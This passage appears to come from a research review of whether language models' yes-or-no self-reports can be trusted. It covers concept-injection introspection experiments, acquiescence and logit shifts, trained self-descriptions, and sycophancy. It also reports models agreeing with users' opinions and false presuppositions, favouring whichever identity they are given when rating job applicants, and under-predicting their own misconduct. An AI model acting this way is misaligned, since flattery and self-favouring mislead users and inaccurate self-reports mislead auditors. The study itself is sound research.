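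Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models to predict their own acquiescence. Using 151 categories of question, they measured how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when answering "yes" endorses it than when answering "no" does, a difference Huang calls pull. Models resembled one another in how often they endorsed each behaviour overall, but hardly at all in pull, so knowing how other models behave is little help in predicting a model's pull.

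| Model | Correlation between predicted and actual gap, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 |

The figures come from 40 categories held out of training. Three of the four models predicted their gap fairly well even before training, perhaps because the prompts showed example questions that a model could try answering. A model may therefore be able to give useful information about its own lean towards yes, at least when it sees the kind of question involved. The skill did not carry over broadly to the nine evaluations of conduct.

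Training a model to describe itself also changes the model, and Blandfort and Pawar warn that it may then partly describe how it behaved before training. By their figures, this was clearest for Qwen2.5 72B, whose predictions fitted its behaviour before training (+0.95) better than its behaviour after training (+0.85).

Yang and colleagues encountered the same problem with claims of ability and largely avoided it through a different way of training. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing correctly between solving a problem and delegating it. The models kept almost all of their original ability, and what they learned carried over to programming. After training only on mathematics or science, the two small Qwen3 models that had attempted every programming problem delegated between 8 and 17 percent of them.

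The trained Qwen models' choices also tracked their own success rates, not just the general difficulty of the problems. The researchers measured difficulty by the success rate of an unrelated small model, OLMoE. With OLMoE's success rate held constant, the partial correlation between a model's choices and its own success rate was between 0.22 and 0.32. With the model's own success rate held constant, the partial correlation between its choices and OLMoE's success rate was at most 0.09. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the untrained models' results, but a comparison with one unrelated model cannot show whether a model's choices reflect its own abilities in particular or what similar models find hard.

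Training models just to copy the correct label ("solve" or "delegate") worked much less well. On average, it left them with about a third of their original accuracy in mathematics. In one such run on science questions, Qwen3 4B became steadily better at identifying the problems it could solve before training, while losing the ability to solve them.

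## Questions about internal states, with the model's activity measured or altered

Researchers can check a model's prediction of how often it will lie by counting its lies, but no later behaviour can show whether it was right to say that it was thinking about the ocean. They therefore create the internal state themselves by altering the model's activity in a known way. They then ask whether it notices anything and compare its answers with those it gives when its activity is unaltered. This yields a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for questions that otherwise have no known answer. But altering a model's activity may also change how readily it answers yes, and most of the dispute about these experiments is over that possibility.

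### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced concept injection in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The method starts with a vector, a list of numbers that stands for a concept in the model's activity. To build one for bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded its activity h at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words:

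v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words).

What remains is roughly what sets bread apart from other topics. Later, while the model is reading something else, the software adds the vector at the same layer:

altered activity = h + α × v(bread).

The number α is the strength of the injection. If it is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model produces nonsense.

In the main experiment, the model reads a message from a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects such a thought and, if it does, which concept the thought concerns. The injection begins just before this question and continues through the reply. A second model scores the reply as a success only if it is coherent, says yes, and names the right concept or a close relative. The yes must also come no later than the name,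 because otherwise the model could write about bread, for example, and then infer from its own words that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. A yes that names the wrong concept counts as a failure, so the 20 percent is not the share of yes answers. The publicly released Claude models made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection.

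If asked "What are you thinking about?", a model with the bread vector in its activity would answer "bread" simply because the vector makes that word likely. Lindsey therefore asked a yes-or-no detection question, since to say yes the model should first have to register that something is unusual. But a vector that pushes every answer towards yes, and then makes the model talk about bread, would produce what looks like a perfect success without the model noticing anything.

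To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and "Do you get tired?" The injections did not make yes answers more common. Lindsey also considered whether the model says yes only so that it can mention the concept. He changed the prompt to invite the model to talk about any concept it liked after answering no, and the detection rate was similar, at 18 percent.

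Lindsey got a less reassuring result from another question, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 said yes 20 percent of the time without an injection and 42 percent of the time with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept, so most of the additional yeses were not evidence of detection.

Another experiment is harder to explain as the injection making the model more likely to say yes. Lindsey prefilled a random word in the model's response and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the word's vector into the model's activity on the text before the word, Opus 4.1 more often claimed to have meant it. Injecting the vector during the later question had no similar effect, although a vector that only made the model more agreeable should have worked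 there too.

### A shift that percentages hide

Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, objected that Lindsey's control questions could not have revealed a general push towards yes. Lindsey counted answers, and an answer changes only when the logit difference between "yes" and "no" gets close to zero. Suppose an injection adds 5 to the logit difference of every question:

| Question | Logit difference | Probability of yes |
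|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 → −7 | 0.0006% → 0.09% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −4 → +1 | 1.8% → 73% |

The injection pushes the answer toward yes by the same amount in both rows. A researcher who asks each question 100 times will see about 73 yeses to the detection question and most likely none to the other, and may conclude that the injection affects only the first. A general push is hardest to detect with control questions that have obvious answers, because they start furthest from zero, even though they seem the safest choice.

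Godet measured the logit difference between yes and no directly, in Mistral Small (22 billion parameters) and some smaller Qwen and Llama models. The injected vector was one of Lindsey's examples, the difference between a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in ordinary type. The control question was "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" As the injection grew stronger, the logit differences for the detection question and the control rose in much the same way, and they followed the same pattern from layer to layer. At a strength of around 6, Mistral answered yes to the detection question and no to the control. It would therefore have passed Lindsey's control, even though both answers were moving towards yes.

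A reader of Godet's post repeated the test on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors built with Lindsey's method. For some concepts, such as "sandwich", the answer to the detection question shifted well before the answer to the control question, while for others, such as "water", the two shifted together. Godet's result may therefore not hold for every vector, even in fairly small models, and Godet notes that the result has no bearing on larger ones.

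### A push towards yes or a drift towards uncertainty

Godet put the effect down to confusion. A disturbed model may not become keener on yes so much as lose its grip on whatever answer it was going to give. In the simplest form, the two accounts are

push towards yes: new logit difference = old + b,
drift towards uncertainty: new logit difference = k × old, with k between 0 and 1.

A push toward yes and a drift toward even odds would both raise the probability of yes on questions the model firmly answers no. On questions it firmly answers yes, a push would make the yes firmer, while drift would weaken it. Drift is not a form of acquiescence, since it favours neither answer, and on its own it can raise the probability of yes no higher than 50 percent.

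A later replication covered 14 open-weight models from five families. It used 50 concepts at seven layers and five strengths, and compared the change in logit difference on the detection question with the change on factual questions whose answer is no. On average, the change was only 0.01 greater on the detection question, which is indistinguishable from zero. Few individual models were close to that average. The change was 4.1 greater on the detection question for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 2.8 smaller for one with 32 billion.

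The model's initial answer explained the shifts better than the subject of the question did. Answers that began as a firm no moved towards yes, and answers that began as a firm yes, such as the answer to "Is the Earth round?", moved towards no. A general push towards yes can't produce the shift towards no.

This finding also makes the average near zero harder to interpret. If injection halves every logit difference, a factual question at −12 rises by 6 and a detection question at −4 rises by 2. The detection question would then score 4 below the control even without any detection, so a score of zero could hide some real detection. A fair comparison needs control questions with the same logit difference before injection as the detection question.

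The same replication included questions about a particular concept, with either that concept or a very different one injected into the model. None of the 14 models was significantly more likely to say yes when the injected concept matched the one in the question, so recognition of that concept did not explain the shift in their answers.

### Injecting first and asking afterwards

In the replication, as in Lindsey's experiment, the injection was still running while the model answered, so it could directly affect whether the model said "yes". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Latent Introspection* by injecting a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the researcher's opening message and a fixed, almost empty reply. They switched the injection off before asking whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. By then, the only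 trace of the concept was in the results the model had stored from processing the earlier text.

With a plain prompt, the probability of yes rose only from 0.2 percent without an injection to 0.3 percent with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model could in principle access its earlier states, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the probability of yes rose from 0.8 percent without an injection to 39.9 percent with one. The added text is highly leading, yet in this model it raised the false-alarm rate, meaning the probability of yes without an injection, by only 0.6 percentage points.

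Control questions with obvious answers, whether yes or no, moved by less than 0.2 points. Those about matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, moved by up to 8 points. Those the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and under several of the prompts they moved more than the detection question did.

Godet's objection applies to the obvious questions here as well, because a change of less than 0.2 points can hide a large shift in logits. An earlier blog post on the same model gives figures precise enough to check. vgel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, injected "cat" and "bread" using the long document and reported the raw probabilities, from which the shifts in logit difference follow:

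| Question | Injected concept | Probability of yes | Shift in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious "no" questions | cat | 0.001% → 0.005% | about +1.6 |
| Obvious "no" questions | bread | 0.001% → 0.003% | about +1.1 |
| Detection question | cat | 0.757% → 53.1% | +5.0 |
| Detection question | bread | 0.757% → 20.2% | +3.5 |

vgel concluded that the injection caused no significant shift towards yes on the control questions. In logits there probably was one, since the probability rose about fivefold for "cat". The figures for the controls are rough, because they are averages over many questions and the smallest are heavily rounded. But even a push of 1.6 would have raised the detection question only from 0.8 to about 4 percent, and it reached 53. Drift does no better as an explanation. The obvious questions started much further from zero, so under drift they should have moved more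 than the detection question, and they moved less.

This is the best evidence against a pure yes-bias in these experiments, but it comes from one model and depends heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of framing and background document. They averaged the hit rate and the share of correct noes, so guessing would score 50 percent, and the results ranged from about that level to 84 percent. The highest score came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", asked after a passage of meaningless Latin filler. A model could answer that question correctly because the concept was prominent, without detecting that anyone had interfered.

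The document that had helped Qwen made Llama 3.3 70B perform worse, raising its false-alarm rate to 97 percent and lowering its score from 75 to 38 percent. These figures imply that Llama said yes in about 73 percent of trials with an injection, less often than in trials without one. The document had made the model strongly inclined to say yes, and the injection weakened that inclination, as drift predicts.

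Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the explanatory document, scores read from a late layer identified "programming" and "truth" more than 95 percent of the time, though the model also often chose these two when a different concept was injected. It almost never identified "bread" or "cats". A yes-bias can't produce correct choices from a list. But the choices may show only that the injected concept was still active, which the researchers accept is not the same as recognising an injection.

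### Control questions closer to the detection question

"Can humans breathe underwater?" differs from the detection question in its setup as well as its answer. Before the detection question, a researcher describes an experiment and says that something will happen on half of the trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, wrote control questions that keep this setup. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in 4 to 32 percent. Neither reported one in the trials without an injection, of which there were 30 and 50 respectively.

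Plain factual questions again showed no general push towards yes. Lederman and Mahowald also measured the scores for "yes" and "no" at intermediate layers. On the factual questions, injection mostly moved the models further towards no, which is also evidence against drift. On the detection question, injection raised the score for "yes" even in trials where the model answered no.

The closer controls gave less support to the idea that models can detect injections. In one, the model read a transcript of a researcher asking another AI model the detection question, and had to judge whether that other model had received an injection. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, a model with a vector injected into its own activity said yes about the other model as often as about itself. At those layers, a yes to the detection question is therefore poor evidence that the model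 noticed anything about itself.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried stranger questions at layers where claims about the other model were rare. In one, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the sensation of having hands. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it could feel the hands. When asked in the same format whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16 percent of coherent replies, and never without an injection.

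Detection rates at these layers were higher, between 30 and 60 percent, so the effect remains after the controls. It may be smaller than those percentages suggest. If the detection question and the question about hands both started with a 1 percent probability of yes, a shift of 3.7 in the logit difference would raise that probability to 29 percent, and only 0.9 more would raise it to 50. Most of the shift could then be common to both questions. This calculation depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and 30 trials without a yes are too few to estimate them precisely.

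The models answered yes more often when asked about themselves than about another model, and Lederman and Mahowald at first took this as evidence that the models have direct access to their own states. But the question about the other model came in a much longer prompt. When they put the question about the model itself into an equally long prompt, its yes rate at the early layers fell to about the same level. A short prompt about another model drew many more yeses than the long one, though often still fewer than the short prompt about the model itself. Lederman and Mahowald now say they are less confident in their conclusion.

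The main finding is about how the models named the injected concept. When Qwen said yes but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 75 percent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had detected anything about the concept's content, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. When the injection stopped before the reply, Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it named the right concept much less often, especially with injections at later layers. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones.

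The model's yes and its naming of the concept therefore seem to come from different processes. A continuing injection gradually steers the model towards the concept, whether or not the model has detected anything. A correct name is therefore weaker evidence for the preceding yes than Lindsey's scoring assumes. The scoring rules out replies that say yes and name something unrelated, but it can't show that the model knew, when it said yes, which concept had been injected.

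### Odd prompts mistaken for injections

A model that can detect something unusual but can't identify it may also be unable to tell where it comes from. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by producing a similar state through text alone. In some trials they injected nothing and instead opened the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with apples. Everything you want to say somehow relates to apples." If the model says yes only when its activity has been altered directly, it should say no in these trials.

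Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, detecting a fair number of injections with very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But both also frequently reported injections in the trials with the odd instruction. Neither of the two available answers described a thought planted by the prompt, which might excuse these reports, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, a manipulation of the text. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" far too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and also failed with three.

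The models still said no on ordinary trials, so these results do not suggest that they say yes to everything. A yes indicated that something was irregular, but not specifically that there had been an injection. A developer who took it to mean that the model's activity had been altered would be wrong whenever a strange prompt had produced the yes. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack introspection, since they think a model could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They also think that even a model that passed the test with three options might be using a simple cue, such as unusually large values in its activity.

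### Components that hold back a yes

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the internal step that leads a model to answer yes after a concept is injected. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. At the settings they used most, the model detected nearly 40 percent of injections and raised no false alarms.

The researchers first tested whether some vectors trigger a detection just because they point in a direction that promotes yes. If so, whenever the vector for "bread minus justice" triggers a detection, the vector for "justice minus bread" should not, because it points the opposite way. But among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both versions triggered a detection in 23 percent of cases, which a single yes direction cannot explain.

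The researchers then found a set of components, which they called "gates", that promote "no". The gates are most active without an injection, and an injection in any direction makes them less active. Many thousands of other components, in layers soon after the injection, respond to particular kinds of injection and together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their no-injection values during injected trials, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Doing the same to the 200 components that most promote "yes" made no meaningful difference.

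In this model, then, an injection produces a yes mostly by removing a default no, rather than by pushing towards yes. The effect may still not be specific to questions about injections. Macar and colleagues describe many of the gates as active just before or within negative answers to questions, not necessarily ones about injections. If the same gates support the no to "Do you have hands you can feel?", suppressing them would produce false yeses there too, much as Lederman and Mahowald observed in Qwen. Injecting concepts during such questions and measuring the gates' activity would test this.

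The default answer of no comes from later training, since the untuned version of Gemma answered yes about 42 percent of the time whether or not there was an injection. That training also produces a direction in the model's activity associated with refusing requests. In tests at a lower injection strength, removing this direction raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent.

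Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can detect much more than it normally reports. But removing the refusal direction may only have lowered the model's threshold for saying yes, without changing its ability to tell injected trials from ordinary ones. With the direction removed, d′ is about 1.8. By the signal detection formulas, a model with the same d′ and a hit rate of 10.8 percent would raise a false alarm about once in 850 trials, so rarely that an experiment could easily record none.

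A second intervention is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained a single fixed vector to make the model's answers correct, and added it to the model's activity in every trial. On 100 concepts not used in the training, the detection rate rose by 75 points and there were still no false alarms, although a lower threshold would normally have produced some.

### Equal shifts on detection and control questions

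Hahami, Sinha and Jain reported the closest match yet between the detection question and a control in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026). They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at eight layers and five strengths. For each of the 40 combinations, they measured how far the logit difference moved on the question "Did you detect an injected thought at SENTENCE 1?" and on factual questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The two shifts correlated at 0.999. The detection question moved on average 0.006 less than the control, well within the margin of error. Hahami and colleagues conclude that injection biases small models towards yes regardless of the question, which fundamentally confounds yes-or-no detection tests in them.

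The equal size of the two shifts at every setting is better evidence than their correlation. Stronger injections shift the answers to both questions more, so the shifts would correlate closely even if the detection question's shift were always twice the control's. For this model, answers to the yes-or-no question gave no evidence that it had noticed an injection.

It is less clear whether a bias towards yes was the cause. The correct answer to every control question was no, so drift towards uncertainty would also have raised the logit difference on all of them. A constant push towards yes is the most natural explanation for equal shifts on the detection and control questions, but drift would also produce them if both sets of questions started from similar logit differences. Adding questions whose correct answer is yes, such as "Is the Earth round?", would separate the two explanations, as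 it did in the replication on 14 models.

Hahami and colleagues also suggest that the problem may not arise in large models, since Lindsey found no increase in yes answers to control questions in Claude. That doesn't follow, because Lindsey reported answers and not logit differences.

Their other tests show that the model was sensitive to injections, despite the lack of a result on the yes-or-no question. They showed it five numbered sentences, injected a concept while it processed one of them, and asked which one. A bias towards yes doesn't favour any answer to this question, and each sentence takes its turn as the correct one, so a preference for a particular number cancels out. At its best setting, Llama 8B chose correctly about 88 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In a version with ten sentences, its average over all the layers and strengths tested was only 16.8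 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so success depends strongly on the settings. The model may also be able to succeed without introspection. An injection could make one sentence stand out and draw the model towards its number, without the model representing that anything had happened to its own activity.

The researchers then trained the models on the ten-sentence task. The smallest, Llama 1B, improved from 9.6 to 60.6 percent on average. It was also asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task not used in training. The best version of this model averaged 52.2 percent, up from 30.2 percent before training but barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

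### Asking changes the state

With concept injection, researchers know in advance which state they are asking about. They have to measure a state that arose by itself, and the timing of the measurement matters. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' ratings of their own states with measurements of the models' activity, and found that the ratings tracked the state after the question much better than the state before it. Processing a question changes a model's activity, so asking disturbs what the researcher wants to measure.

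A rating can then be accurate and still mislead an auditor who wants to know the model's state during a task. Comparing the rating only with activity recorded after the question would make the model's reports about its earlier state look more accurate than they are. Early injection of the kind Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used is less prone to this problem, because the researcher sets the state before the model reads the question and knows that state without relying on the answer.

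## Why a model leans towards yes or towards no

When asked about injected thoughts, Gemma 3 27B answers no by default, but its untuned version says yes almost as often as no. The lean towards no therefore comes from training. Reversing the question, or asking the same question about another model, can also narrow down the cause of a lean.

A model's lean towards yes or no has five main possible causes. One of the words "yes" and "no" may be more common than the other in the text the model learned from. The model may be agreeing with the user. Training may have taught it particular statements about itself, such as that it has no feelings. It may have no access to the relevant fact and answer an easier question instead. Or it may favour whichever answer makes it look good. The table shows the answers to expect under each explanation, using "Did you write this essay?" as the question and "Did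 someone else write this essay?" as its reverse.

| Explanation | Question and its reverse | Same question about another model | Untuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Same word both times | Same lean | Lean already present |
| Agreement with the user | "Yes" both times, or whatever the user suggests | Same lean, if the user suggests the same thing | Weaker lean |
| Trained self-description | Opposite words, same claim | Lean weakens or disappears | No lean |
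| Missing access | Opposite words if the easier question yields a guess, otherwise the same default word | Much the same answer | Equally uninformative, but the default may differ |
| Self-favouring | Opposite words, the more flattering claim | Lean weakens or reverses | Weaker, if the model's identity comes from training |

A model that has learned to deny authorship answers "no" when asked whether it wrote an essay and "yes" when asked whether someone else did. An accurate model gives the same answers about an essay it didn't write. Reversing the question therefore reveals a preference for one word or for agreeing, but not a trained denial or a flattering claim.

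### Word frequency

Zhao and colleagues found in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) that when GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into categories, it tended to choose categories with more common names (the correlation was 0.67). It also favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt or near its end, so a run of questions answered "no" might make another "no" more likely.

Word frequency does not seem to be the main cause, because it would make a model lean the same way on every kind of question and make models trained on similar text lean alike. Most of Bhatt and Ivanova's model families changed direction from one set of questions to the other. In Huang's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred the word "no", while its successor, Sonnet 5, had the strongest preference for "yes" of any model tested, even though the two presumably learned from much of the same text. *Benchmarking LLM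 Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports strong leans in both directions among current models.

Bhatt and Ivanova also asked whether people say yes too often because they hear "yes" more often than "no". A language model learns from words alone, so it should pick up any such bias from the language. Because the models showed no consistent yes-bias, Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that the human bias has mainly social causes. The argument is weaker for children, who learn from speech rather than web pages.

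These results don't rule out a subtler version of the explanation. In the training text, "no" may be more common after some kinds of question, because people asked whether they lied or cheated usually deny it. A model that learned this pattern would deny misconduct without any special training. But this version could explain almost any lean, and testing it would require counting the answers to similar questions in the training text.

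Studies comparing tuned and untuned models disagree about whether tuning reduces the bias. Bhatt and Ivanova found less bias after instruction tuning. *RBCorr* (2026) found the same, along with a moderate lean towards "no" across the models it tested. Both used questions with correct answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder studied moral dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025) and found that most models leaned towards "no", so their advice reversed depending on how the question was worded. They traced this lean to training after pretraining. The science news site PsyPost reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had a strong bias, while the pretrained version and a version trained further on data from psychology experiments did not. Further training therefore does not always produce the bias.

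Both results could be right, because later training may have two effects. It may make a model better at factual questions, so that the model is unsure less often and a lean towards yes or no changes fewer of its answers. It may also add habits that appear when a question has no correct answer. Most questions about a model's own states are probably closer to the dilemmas than to the factual questions.

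### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy has a clearer link to training. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues, among others, traced it to training on people's ratings of replies. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that in Google's PaLM models, sycophancy on questions without correct answers increased with model size and instruction tuning. The models also endorsed a user's wrong sums even when they could identify the errors.

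Parikh tracked how telling a model "I've settled on Luna" affected its agreement over the course of training, using four open models whose developers published intermediate versions. The statement changed agreement by between −1 and 19 percentage points in the untuned versions and raised it by 18 to 36 points in the finished ones, and the effect grew in all four models. The sharpest rise, from 19 to 42 points in OLMo 3.1 32B, came by the end of a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Two untuned versions already showed a sizeable effect, so some agreement comes from learning to predict text.

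A plain question gives a model little to agree with. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found substantially less sycophancy when users asked a question than when they made a statement. First-person statements increased sycophancy further. Sycophancy should therefore affect a model's answer to "Did you write this?" much less than its response to "I think you wrote this."

A model can lean strongly towards yes when asked whether it agrees with a stated opinion. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, told Llama 3 8B that it was a friend having a casual conversation, then gave it an opinion and, separately, the opposite opinion, asking each time whether it agreed, yes or no. On 7 of the 25 topics, including cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model usually agreed with both, at an average rate of 93 percent. But it agreed with plainly false claims,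 such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6 percent of the time.

The model's answers on factual statements do not rule out a simple yes-bias, because such a bias mainly decides close calls. In his next experiment, Buchan added a direction that promotes disagreement to the model's activity. Agreement on the seven matters of taste fell by 89 percent, while agreement with true statements, which had started about as high, fell by only 14 percent. If questions about a model's inner processing resemble questions of taste, such as those about cats and dogs, a user's suggestion could easily decide the answer.

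Repeating a question can also act as a suggestion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking models "Are you sure?" made them abandon correct answers. A model that changes its answer about authorship when asked again may be responding only to the apparent doubt.

### Questions that take something for granted

A question can also imply a claim without stating it as an opinion. Lehr and colleagues asked several models questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that they were Claude 2.0. This resembles acquiescence about the self, although neither model had been told anything about its identity in that conversation.

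The larger measurements concern facts about the world. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. The researchers presented each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for it. Models that reasoned before answering failed to reject 26 to 42 percent of the false claims on average across the five wordings, and 37 to 70 percent with the strongest wording. Because the strongest wording asks for supporting evidence, some of those failures may come from following an instruction.

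Reasoning helped overall, but not always by improving the models' judgment. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B rejected 67 percent of false claims, up from 55 percent, but endorsed only 70 percent of true ones, down from 77, so part of its improvement on false claims came from agreeing less with everything. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both. Of 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim, 57 percent included written reasoning that expressed uncertainty.

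Models usually answer no when asked "Did you write this?" or "Would you lie?", although both questions suggest a yes. Neither sycophancy nor a failure to challenge the question can explain these denials of authorship and misconduct.

### What developers teach models to say about themselves

The most direct way to give a model a self-description is through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. In Lehr and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's output described its system prompt as beginning with a statement that it was ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. GPT-4o no longer favoured its own name when used through the developer interface without that line. A correct answer to "Are you ChatGPT?" may therefore come from the system prompt.

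Training can have the same effect without any visible text. A trained denial should be specific to questions about "you". Lehr and colleagues did not test this, but it fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predicted exactly zero misconduct more often for themselves than for a typical AI assistant. GPT-5's stated reluctance to claim authorship without certainty also reads like a learned rule.

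Cheung, Maier and Lieder's finding shows that training can produce a lean that nobody intended. The chatbot version of Llama gave the same answer when a question was reworded, even though this reversed its moral position. If its developers had taught it that position, it would have kept the position and changed its answer. Maximilian Maier told PsyPost that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

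Training against agreement can also have narrow effects. Many recent models agree less often when a user adds "right?", but Parikh's four open models did not do this at any stage of training. He suggests that newer commercial models get a training step that the open ones lack, though he cannot identify it from his data. The same commercial models agree more when the user states their preference without "right?", so they have not learned to discount leading questions in general. If this carries over to self-reports, a model could answer no to "You wrote this, right?" because of the phrasing alone.

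The comparison with an untuned model has two weaknesses. A model trained only to predict text has no settled role as an assistant, so the "you" in a question could refer to any character in a document. Gemma's even split between yes and no before tuning may mean that it had no self-description, or that the question was not yet about it. The comparison also shows only that later training changed the answer, not whether the developer deliberately trained the model to give that answer or whether it came from a general habit of caution.

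### Answering an easier question

A model that cannot look up whether it wrote an essay can instead judge whether the essay sounds AI-written or is good. A model asked whether it can solve a problem can instead judge whether the problem looks routine. Several earlier results fit this kind of substitution. Models tended to claim to have written the texts they rated highly, and their forecasts of their own conduct were no more accurate than their forecasts for AI agents in general.

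The easier question also determines which way the model leans. A single programming task usually looks solvable, which favours yes, while an essay pasted in by a user usually comes from someone else, which favours no. Missing access therefore explains why an answer is uninformative, but does not by itself predict whether the answer will be yes or no.

Sometimes no easier question is available and the model has only a default. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, studied this case with four models: GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They sorted questions from seven datasets into those that a model could answer correctly, those that it answered wrongly and those that it said it could not answer. They then asked each question in two forms. One required a yes or a no, and the other a choice between two full answers,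 so the model never had to produce the word "no". For each form, they calculated

Δ = accuracy when the answer is no − accuracy when the answer is yes.

In terms of the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f, this is (1 − f) − h, which is Bhatt and Ivanova's bias score with the sign reversed. A positive Δ means a lean towards no. The measure of bias is then

negative bias = ½ (Δ for yes-or-no questions − Δ for choices).

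The subtraction removes any tendency to reject the proposition itself and leaves the effect of having to answer "yes" or "no". If a model has a Δ of 0.30 in the yes-or-no form and 0.10 in the other, its negative bias is 0.10.

The bias was strongest on questions the models could not answer, where it was positive in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers added "unanswerable" as an option, many of the noes turned out to mean "I don't know". The table covers questions that the model could not answer and whose correct answer was yes.

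| Model | Yes answers that became "unanswerable" | No answers that became "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 41% |

The extra option also led the models to withdraw some correct answers to questions they could answer. Giving the models a passage with the relevant facts reduced the bias too, which supports the idea that missing knowledge causes it. But asking them to reason step by step usually increased the bias.

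None of these questions was about the model itself. If the same default applies to self-reports, a "no" to "Did you notice anything unusual?" may mean only that the model had no information to base an answer on. Some models don't have this default and mostly guess when they do not know a fact.

### Favouring itself

Lehr and colleagues found that models favour whichever name they are given, even one with no reputation. When told that they were "Kingo", an invented AI, models favoured Kingo's fictitious maker. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened its preference for a rival, so the mere mention of a name does not explain the effect.

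The preference also affected practical judgments, though the effect was small in absolute terms. GPT-4o rated job applicants on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave 5.17 to an applicant who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. The model favoured the option linked to its assigned identity in 20 of 24 such comparisons, which covered applicants, security software and medical chatbots. Telling the model to be neutral barely changed this.

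Self-favouring also fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models predicted less misconduct and more correct answers for themselves than for other AI agents. It explains the authorship results poorly, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 denied writing almost everything, including their own good writing. If self-favouring were the main cause, they would have claimed more of the good writing.

### Deference and low effort

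Sycophancy is the nearest counterpart to human deference, but it does not follow status in the same way. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated opinion changed models' answers, while the user's stated expertise had a negligible effect. However, Anagnostidis and Bulian (2024), cited in *Claim Framing*, found that a source's authority did matter.

Models do not always agree more when the user sounds more certain. *SWAY* (2026) found more sycophancy as users expressed more commitment, but Parikh found more agreement with "maybe?" than with "right?" in 103 of 106 models. One reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" makes a weaker claim, which is easier to accept. But "I should go with Luna, maybe?" also drew 21 points more agreement than the same sentence with "right?", and the weaker claim should matter less there.

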